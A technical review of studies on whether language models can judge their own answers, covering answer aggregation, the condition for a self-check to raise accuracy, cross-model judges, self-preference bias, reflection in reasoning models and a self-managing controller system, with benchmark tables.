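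| Questions | Llama 3 8B: pick | New answer | Vote | GPT-4o mini: pick | New answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.0 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| MATH | 31.3 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 35.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| MMLU | 64.5 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| SVAMP | 87.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |

Writing an answer with the candidates as hints did better than picking one of them in nine of these ten comparisons and tied in the other. It also did better in all six comparisons on programming and open-ended tasks, where a vote over final answers isn't possible. Its advantage over a majority vote was smaller, with six wins, three losses and a tie.

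Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to training, which teaches models to continue text but not to compare answers. In one of their examples, two of Llama 3 8B's three candidates had the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have picked it. The model wrote a new solution that reached the right answer more directly than the one correct candidate had.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, though. A model that writes a new answer works through the problem again, while a model that picks only has to give a candidate's number. The extra reasoning could account for some or all of the gain. A better test would have the model reason about the candidates at similar length before picking one.

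The freedom to go beyond the list also didn't help much. The new answers scored 32.5% on MATH, while a perfect chooser among Llama 3 8B's candidates would have scored 47.3%. Writing new answers could in principle beat that score, but here many of them were wrong even though a correct candidate was available.

Repeating the process can bring larger gains. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) start with a pool of sampled solutions. The model sees a few chosen at random and writes an improved one, repeating this until it has replaced the whole pool. After several such rounds, the software returns a random solution from the last pool, so the model never has to explicitly judge solutions or choose the best one.

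With 16 solutions in the pool, four in each prompt and ten rounds, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. This required generating at least 160 solutions per puzzle, so the gain over a single answer overstates the method's advantage over alternatives that use the same amount of computation. Venkatraman and colleagues also report that, with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the method outperformed approaches that only sample in parallel or only revise in sequence on tests that included mathematics and programming.

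If each prompt contained only one earlier solution, the method would be ordinary self-revision. Including just two led to significantly better results than including one, which suggests that the model benefits from having different attempts to compare or combine.

That benefit shrinks if the solutions become too similar. The model tends to reuse reasoning that appears in several of them, so a shared mistake can also spread, as happened with the unavailable tool in Buvanesh and colleagues' test. A larger pool preserves more variety, but good ideas take more rounds to spread.

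## When does a self-check raise accuracy, and would another model do better?

A self-check can raise accuracy if the model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones and has enough attempts to replace the answers it rejects. A different model often judges the answers better, but other models also tend to miss a strong solver's mistakes.

### The condition for a gain

The simplest way to use a verdict is to resample. The model answers, judges its answer, and tries again until it accepts one. If every attempt has the same chance of being right and the attempts never run out, the accuracy of the final answers equals the judge's precision. Verifier gain is precision minus *p*, the solver's accuracy without a check. Putting the formula for precision into this definition and simplifying gives:

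verifier gain = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *r*) − *a*] / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The denominator can't be negative, and *p*(1 − *p*) is positive if the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The gain is therefore positive only if 1 − *r* > *a*, meaning that the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The solver's accuracy affects only the size of the gain.

A judge can give mostly accurate verdicts and still be useless. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts everything. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, but the gain is zero because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (1 − *r* = *a* = 1). Another judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are only 80% accurate, but 97% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 7 points over the solver alone.

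The formula can overestimate accuracy when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a solver always gets one question right and another wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, and the judge from the earlier worked example (*a* = 0.4, *r* = 0.1) has a precision of 69% over both questions together. Resampling still can't raise accuracy, because every attempt at the harder question is wrong and the judge will eventually accept one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the result for each question and then averaging. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

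Verifier gain is still useful for comparing judges. Lu and colleagues had 12 models judge one another's answers and their own, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

### When the attempts run out

Even a good judge can lower accuracy if the solver has few attempts. Iyengar counts a question as wrong if the judge accepts none of the answers. If *A* is the share of answers that the judge accepts and *N* is the number of attempts, then for questions of equal difficulty:

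accuracy = precision × [1 − (1 − *A*)ᴺ]

The table applies this to a solver that is right 60% of the time. The lenient judge is the one from the worked example. The strict judge accepts only 5% of wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones.

| Attempts | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 64% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| No limit | 77% | 94% |

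With one attempt, both judges do worse than no check. The strict judge needs three attempts to beat the unchecked solver and five to beat the lenient judge.

The same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. An agent resolved 32.5% of them with a single attempt. Discarding the fixes that a language model judge scored below 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes worked and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

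Lu and colleagues instead kept the last answer if the judge had rejected all ten. With that rule, limiting the number of attempts can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

Extra attempts also can't remove the wrong answers that a judge accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computation doesn't help to distinguish those answers from right ones. The judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, therefore limits the accuracy that extra attempts can reach.

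### Checking every step

The same condition applies when a model checks each step of its reasoning. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved this for a simplified problem with *n* steps, where a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. The model samples each step again until it accepts one. Let *μ* be the chance that a newly sampled step is right, and let *a* and *r* now be the error rates for steps. Without checks, accuracy is *μ*ⁿ. With checks, it is the precision for a single step raised to the same power:

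accuracy with checks = (*μ*(1 − *r*) / [*μ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *μ*)*a*])ⁿ

By the theorem, with unlimited attempts, checking does at least as well as not checking if and only if *a* + *r* ≤ 1. This is the earlier condition rearranged, and checks make no difference when *a* + *r* = 1. To help, the judge only has to be better than guessing, and small improvements to each step compound. On a ten-step problem where each step is right 90% of the time, accuracy without checks is 35%. A judge with *a* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1 raises the reliability of each step to 95% and overall accuracy to 62%.

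False acceptances reduce accuracy, while false rejections use up attempts. In this example, the model samples about 12 steps on average to reach a correct answer. If the judge rejected half of the right steps instead of a tenth, the model would sample about 20. Yu and colleagues therefore consider false rejections the worse error when computation is limited.

The proof assumes that a rejection reveals nothing about the next attempt. In practice, a model whose steps keep being rejected may be unable to find a correct next step. Yu and colleagues show that the check must meet a stricter condition in that case.

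One study trained tiny models, with 1 million to 16 million weights, to judge their own steps in multiplication and Sudoku, so its results are only a contrast to work on frozen models. On the harder problems of the kind seen in training, checking helped the two larger sizes but not the smallest. Reinforcement learning then reduced false rejections in multiplication but increased false acceptances, so it mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

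### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how the benefit of self-evaluation changes with model size. Its generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or weighting them by the judge's scores, minus their accuracy before. When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the judge's precision minus the model's accuracy, calculated for each question and then averaged.

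They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement on that question. For example, raising accuracy from 60% to 77% achieves about 43% of the possible improvement.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model generated 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all checking methods. When the models reasoned before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, which makes sense because stronger solvers leave fewer errors to remove.

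Verdicts with written reasoning were more stable than multiple-choice verdicts, in which the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct". Verdicts with written reasoning always raised accuracy for medium and large models. Multiple-choice verdicts sometimes left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, even for Qwen-1.5 32B.

In one comparison, multiple-choice verdicts tended to change accuracy drastically on individual questions, while reasoned yes-or-no verdicts improved most questions slightly. The steadier reasoned verdicts did not always produce larger gains. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points from multiple-choice verdicts and 1.3 from reasoned ones, while the 72B model gained 2.4 and 2.5. The methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. The 72B model gained 3.7 points when an answer had to pass a multiple-choice check, a yes-or-no check and a minimum score.

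### Why a Sudoku is easier to check than a fact

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, which requires a model to recall facts. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, and they gained a great deal. The table shows the accuracy of three Qwen-2 models before checking, in percent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Natural Questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
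|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking a completed Sudoku requires nothing beyond the grid itself, but a model checking the name of an author or a capital city without a reference has to rely on the same knowledge it used to answer. The figures for Natural Questions come from multiple-choice verdicts, the less stable method, so they may understate how much reasoned verdicts could improve accuracy.

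Satisfiability puzzles are easy to check for the same reason Sudoku is. In the ones Lu and colleagues used, a solver may have to consider up to 256 combinations of values, but a judge has to read at most eight clauses. Checking the product of two four-by-four matrices isn't similarly easier than calculating it, because the obvious check is to calculate all 16 entries again.

Self-checks added little on any of the nine sets of questions Lu and colleagues used, so differences between the sets appeared mainly when models judged other models' answers. Checking added most on Sudoku, satisfiability, GSM8K and AIME. It added less on matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, graduate-level science and two parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

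The smaller models probably failed to carry out the Sudoku check, which takes little computation, just as GPT-4 failed to check graph colourings in Stechly and colleagues' study. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw many examples of checking mathematics in training, but few of checking Sudoku.

More recent evidence shows that models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall. *The Future of Facts* describes an experiment in which eight open models learned invented facts through further training. All of them could verify a fact before they could produce it. Newer commercial models show the same gap for facts that are moderately well covered online. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge scores it was given, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

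Those rates probably overstate the value of a self-check, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores and a model has more trouble rejecting its own mistakes. Still, a self-check can raise accuracy on factual questions, as it did in the trivia test with Gemma.

After further training on an updated version of a fact, the open models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old answers as correct. A model that judges this way would let outdated answers through.

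### Thirty-seven models as judges

Lu and colleagues tested whether a different model makes a better judge, using 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Sixteen were base models, and 21 had received further training. The study compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Each judge reasoned before giving a verdict.

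Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than less accurate models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

These averages don't isolate the effect of family, because the solver changes along with the arrangement. A strong model judging itself checks a strong solver's answers, but when it judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes are more common and easier to find. The family labels are also imprecise, because the DeepSeek models in the test are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 but count as a separate family.

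Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers. Across 24 solver-judge pairs from the same model family and 108 from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Among pairs from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose.

Another measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result across families. Within families, the gain rose very slightly with similarity. Even this evidence does not separate similarity from ability, since two models that are usually right tend to write similar solutions.

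Training for reasoning raised the average solving accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%, but it reduced their gain from checking their own answers. The trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their wrong ones. Their gain from judging other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its self-evaluation to the same degree.

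This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that self-checks help more as pretraining compute grows. Lu and colleagues point out that Song's study covered older models. In their own test, the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained more from self-checks than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did.

One proposed explanation is that newer models gain less because they already check their work while solving. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, another check adds little. A search of the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a model can write "wait" without correcting anything.

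The two studies also used different measures. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew, while verifier gain is an absolute difference. Their absolute gap didn't grow steadily either.

### Strong solvers' mistakes fool other models too

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers from all 15 to separate the effect of the solver's strength from that of the judge's. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Song and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains that grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the solver's.

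Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound.

Programming tests have the same weakness, even though no language model judges the programs. Iyengar compared a standard set of tests with a more thorough set on programs from 17 models. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

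Judges accepted more right answers on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not clearly vary with difficulty. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

Another model is most useful as a judge when the solver is fairly weak and the judge can solve the problem. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. With strong solvers, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o did little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither judge raised accuracy much.

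### Do models favour their own answers?

A model could also judge its own work poorly because it favours its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between two summaries of a news article, one of which the model had written itself. They showed each pair in both orders, because reversing the order often changed a model's choice (in 25% of cases for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

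Differences in quality can't explain all of the models' preference for their own work. If both models judged only on quality and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own only 30% of the time. But in every pairing, the rates at which the two models preferred their own work added up to more than 100%.

GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of the other models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the versions that recognised it better also preferred it more strongly. In one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Recognition may therefore contribute to the preference, but summaries have no single right answer against which to measure bias.

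In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with known answers. When exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own MATH-500 answer, that answer was the right one 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

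Both figures can be true because the model was usually the one with the right answer. A judge that always chose its own answer would also look mostly justified, just as a judge that accepts every answer looks accurate when the solver is strong. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for wrong answers.

Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism, since it may be unable to identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, it didn't prefer the original because it wrote it. The table shows the average probability the judge gave to its own inferior answer, and how far this exceeded the probability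 it gave to the other model's.

| Judge | Task | Own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Open-ended instructions | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended instructions | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
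| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

Most of the apparent bias disappears in these examples, and for two of the judges the excess is negative. Across 16 models and reproductions of four earlier experiments, about half of the reported preferences were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias isn't trivial, and it was greater in larger Qwen2.5 models on open-ended instructions, where a panel of other language models decided which answer was better. With this control, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias, a weaker result than Chen and colleagues'.

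Uncertainty about the right answer seems to explain much of the apparent favouritism, at least on questions with a known answer. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models were about equally lenient whether or not they had just written the reasoning they judged. Replacing the judge with another model of similar ability won't help if that model is uncertain about the same questions.

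### Adding more judges

A panel of judges isn't necessarily more reliable than one judge, because most of its members can make the same mistake. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%.

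For a solver of given accuracy, precision depends on the ratio between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. That ratio was 1.84 for a single verdict and 1.79 for a majority vote of nine verdicts. The extra verdicts changed the accuracy of the final answers by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points when the solver gave four answers per question and by 4.8 points when it gave 64.

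The best use of a fixed budget therefore has to be measured for each combination of solver, judge and task. Iyengar's method estimates the error rates from a small sample with known answers, then chooses how many answers and verdicts to request. On new questions, its best versions came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

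## Do reasoning models gain from a further check?

Reasoning models can gain from a further check, but the gains vary widely, and few studies compare them with the gains from a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. Lu and colleagues found that these models gained little from judging their own answers, possibly because they already check their work as they solve a problem.

### What happens after the first answer

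Suppose a reasoning model reaches 70 on the pencil problem and keeps writing. It might add 34 and 36 again, get 70 again and stop, or it might redo the subtraction, get 24 and change its answer to 60. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often each happens. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line where a chain reached a possible final answer, and software checked whether that answer was right. People reviewed the marks in 100 chains and agreed with 94% of the marks.

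Kang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean the text between one answer and the next in a model's reasoning. More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because one chain can contain several reflections. The 100 reviewed chains contained 426 answers, or about 326 reflections after the first answers. If six of those reflections had corrected a wrong answer, they would be less than 2% of the total but could raise accuracy by six points.

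Stopping the model early measures the gain from further reasoning more directly. When software ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting the model continue past that point removed about a fifth of the errors but used 43% more tokens. The loss from stopping early was larger on the hard AIME 2025 problems (5.8 points) than on MATH-500 (3.0 points), where it halved the length of the reasoning. A small trained model detected the first answer, and its mistakes may account for some of the loss.

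The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they weren't directing their checks to where errors were most likely.

Reinforcement learning seems to work mainly by improving first answers rather than these checks. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. First answers became more accurate by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training on more examples of successful corrections didn't improve the checks either. The researchers trained two ordinary models on reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B, varying the share of chains containing a correction from 0% to 100%. At every share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

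### Checks along the way

A model can also check a step long before it reaches an answer. In the pencil problem, it might redo 40 − 16 before turning to the boxes. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such checks in four reasoning models in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using GPT-5 to label the steps in the models' chains. "Rechecks", which test an earlier result, and "rethinks", which change the approach, together often made up a third or more of a chain. In Qwen3-8B's chains, 40% to 58% of these steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing to correct.

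If most steps are right, most checks will only confirm them, but a rare correction can still decide the answer. Long and colleagues therefore tested what happens without the checks. They used a small classifier to detect the start of each recheck, then inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking.

In a selective version, the software looked up the 30 most similar rechecks from the same model's earlier work and intervened only if more than 80% of them had found no error. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. These averages are recalculated from the paper's scores for each set because its printed averages don't match those scores.

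| Model | No intervention | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.8 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

Trying to suppress every recheck lowered accuracy by one to two points and shortened the reasoning chains by 11% to 13%. Selective suppression shortened them by 8% to 9% with little effect on accuracy. The sentence inserted to suppress a recheck didn't always work, since a model sometimes began another check straight afterwards, so removing every recheck might lower accuracy further.

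The share of useful checks also depends on which checks the researchers count. In the store of 10,000 earlier rechecks, about 30% found an error, at least twice the share in the chains Long and colleagues analysed.

### Silent corrections

A model may also correct an error without writing that it has done so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models and let them continue. They then compared the result at the end of the reasoning with the model's final answer. In one example, the planted error led to a result of $20 in the reasoning, but the model's final answer was the correct $18.

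On GSM8K problems with a planted error, the three DeepSeek-R1 models tested gave the right final answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It gave the right final answer without openly correcting the error in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

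The models might have remembered the answers from training, or ignored their reasoning and solved the problem afresh. But silent recovery also occurred on newly written problems and when the researchers hid the question, which counts against both explanations. (The reasoning still contained numbers from the question, so a model could redo the faulty sum.)

Models recovered much less often from their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that they did so in at most 1.9% of all answers. Among cases where the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the recovery rate was 5% to 11% on GSM8K and 0% to 9% on MATH-500, though the higher MATH-500 rates are based on one or two answers per model. These rates exclude errors that a model corrected before its reasoning ended. Still, the contrast fits Tsui's results on planted and natural errors.

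Phan and colleagues also changed how critical the models were by adjusting their activations, without changing the weights. They subtracted the average activations in ordinary runs from those in runs with a silent correction, then added the difference while the model worked. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the difference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

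On ordinary problems the gains were smaller, and a few scores fell slightly. One of the larger gains, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, is hard to interpret because the same model scored about 96% on it elsewhere in the paper.

### Another revision after the reasoning

In a test in *BiVerify* (2026), prompted revision helped a model more when it had already reasoned at length, the opposite of what we would expect if the checks a model makes while reasoning made later ones redundant. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its thinking mode on and off, and the percentages imply that it used 170 competition problems. With thinking off, the model solved 62 problems both before and after revising its answers with Self-Refine, a feedback loop from 2023. With thinking on, revision raised the number from 64 to 70.

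The gain may partly reflect a poor first attempt. Four of the six extra problems came from AIME 2025, where the model had initially solved 11 problems with thinking on and 15 with it off. Revision raised the thinking-on score to 15 but lost two problems on another set. Since each problem is worth about 0.6 points, a test of this size can show that a further revision sometimes helps a reasoning model, but it is too small to estimate how much.

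### Choosing the best of eight answers

A reasoning model can also judge several finished answers. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each question eight times and then scored its own answers in two ways:

- It reasoned about the whole solution and ended with 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The probability of 1 was the score.
- It reasoned about each step separately, with the earlier steps in the prompt, and software combined the scores.

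The software averaged the two scores and returned the answer with the highest average. Reasoning models write a short summary after their chain of thought, and the model judged the steps of that summary. To judge the whole solution, the researchers tried both the summary and the full chain. The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Questions | One answer | Verdict on summary | Verdict on full chain | Perfect chooser |
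|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 15 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| AMC 2023 (83) | 71 | 74 | 73 | 77 |

On AIME, a perfect chooser would have got ten more questions right than a single attempt, and the model's choices gained five or seven of those ten. On the easier AMC problems, they gained two or three of a possible six. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over the same eight answers, which would have needed no further calls. The results therefore show that the model's chosen answers were better than a single attempt, but not that its judgement improved on a majority vote.

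The model did outperform four judges trained for the purpose, which gave scores without writing any reasoning. Each judge chose among 64 of the model's answers. The best scores on the two sets were 18 and 73 correct answers, and one judge lowered the AIME score to 12.

The only equal-compute comparison had reasoning models judge other models' answers rather than their own. The answers came from three ordinary models on seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming. Having a reasoning model choose among eight answers used about as much computation as having a trained judge choose among 64 without written reasoning, and scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher. In that setting, using a fixed amount of computation for careful verdicts worked better than using it to generate more answers. A model judging itself may gain less, because it is more likely to repeat the mistakes it made when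 solving the problem.

Judging one step at a time was also better than repeating a judgement of the whole solution. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 54.5 with a single reading and 60.9 with the majority of eight readings. With a separate verdict on each step, which cost about as much as the eight readings, it scored 64.8. (The score is out of 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms.)

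Separate verdicts make a judge stricter, but some of the rejections that look mistaken are correct. The researchers examined 90 solutions with correct final answers in which a reasoning model had flagged a step as wrong. In 44% of them, the flagged step contained an error. An experiment that checks only final answers would count all 90 as false rejections.

Training a model specifically to judge can improve its verdicts, at least when the model is small. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* used three Qwen2.5 models, training one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The models then judged solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The 1.5B model was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training had nearly the same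 effect, raising accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8% and 69.5%. The researchers also combined the 1.5B model's verdicts with a majority vote over its own answers. Before training, the verdicts added nothing reliable to the vote: they hardly changed the score on MATH-500 and lowered it from 14.3% to 10.7% on another set. After the model had learned to judge, adding its verdicts raised the score on three of four sets and left the fourth unchanged. The model's small size therefore didn't prevent it from learning to judge better.

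### A model that manages its own attempts

Choosing once from a fixed list is a simple use of self-evaluation. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, had frozen models judge a growing pool of their own work and decide what to do next. The same model plays every role. As a worker, it writes solutions, checks or repairs. As a controller, it repeats four stages:

1. It assesses each new candidate as likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed, and updates a short account of progress.
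2. It proposes what to do next, such as checking a doubtful lemma or trying another approach.
3. It decides which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It sends the chosen work to one or more workers with the relevant earlier attempts, or stops and submits a candidate.

The controller's instructions tell it to continue by default, and to stop only if it would stake the run on a candidate being right.

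The main comparison is with a simpler system that uses the same workers but makes each decision in a single call, with the whole history in its context. Both systems could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The proof set has 30 olympiad-style problems, ARC-AGI-2 contains the grid puzzles mentioned earlier, and LongCoT-mini has 507 problems that take many steps. Each cell shows the simpler system's score, then the four-stage system's score, both in percent.

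| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four-stage system scored higher than the simpler one in all 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.6 to 4.2 points in each set. Both systems were allowed the same number of calls, but they used different amounts of computation. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the simpler system stopped after about 18% of its calls, while the four-stage system used nearly all of them. Calls also differ in length. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls under the simpler system as the budget grew, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

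With a small budget, the extra deliberation could lower the score. On ProgramBench with a budget of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the four stages and 62.7% without them.

Much of the improvement came because the pool contained a correct candidate more often. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of runs that produced a correct proof rose by 20 percentage points. The staged system made more attempts and built more of them on earlier work, so its judgements helped direct the search as well as pick the final answer.

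The controller's verdicts sometimes predicted correctness much better than the workers' confidence in their own answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs, the workers' confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. Both judgements came from the same model, but the controller examined a finished proof as a separate task and knew about the other attempts. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and nearly disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

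Better verdicts didn't always lead to better final choices. Dahal and colleagues compared each submission with a random pick from the run's last candidates. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the staged system beat the random pick by 11 points and the simpler system beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simpler system had a slight advantage.

The staged system also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. In the runs the researchers sampled, further checking had led the system away from answers that were already right, much as repeated revision did with older models.

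The experiment changed the stages, the memory and the context length together, so it can't show how much the assessments contributed on their own. It also doesn't include a majority vote over 100 separate answers, which would have been possible on ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini.

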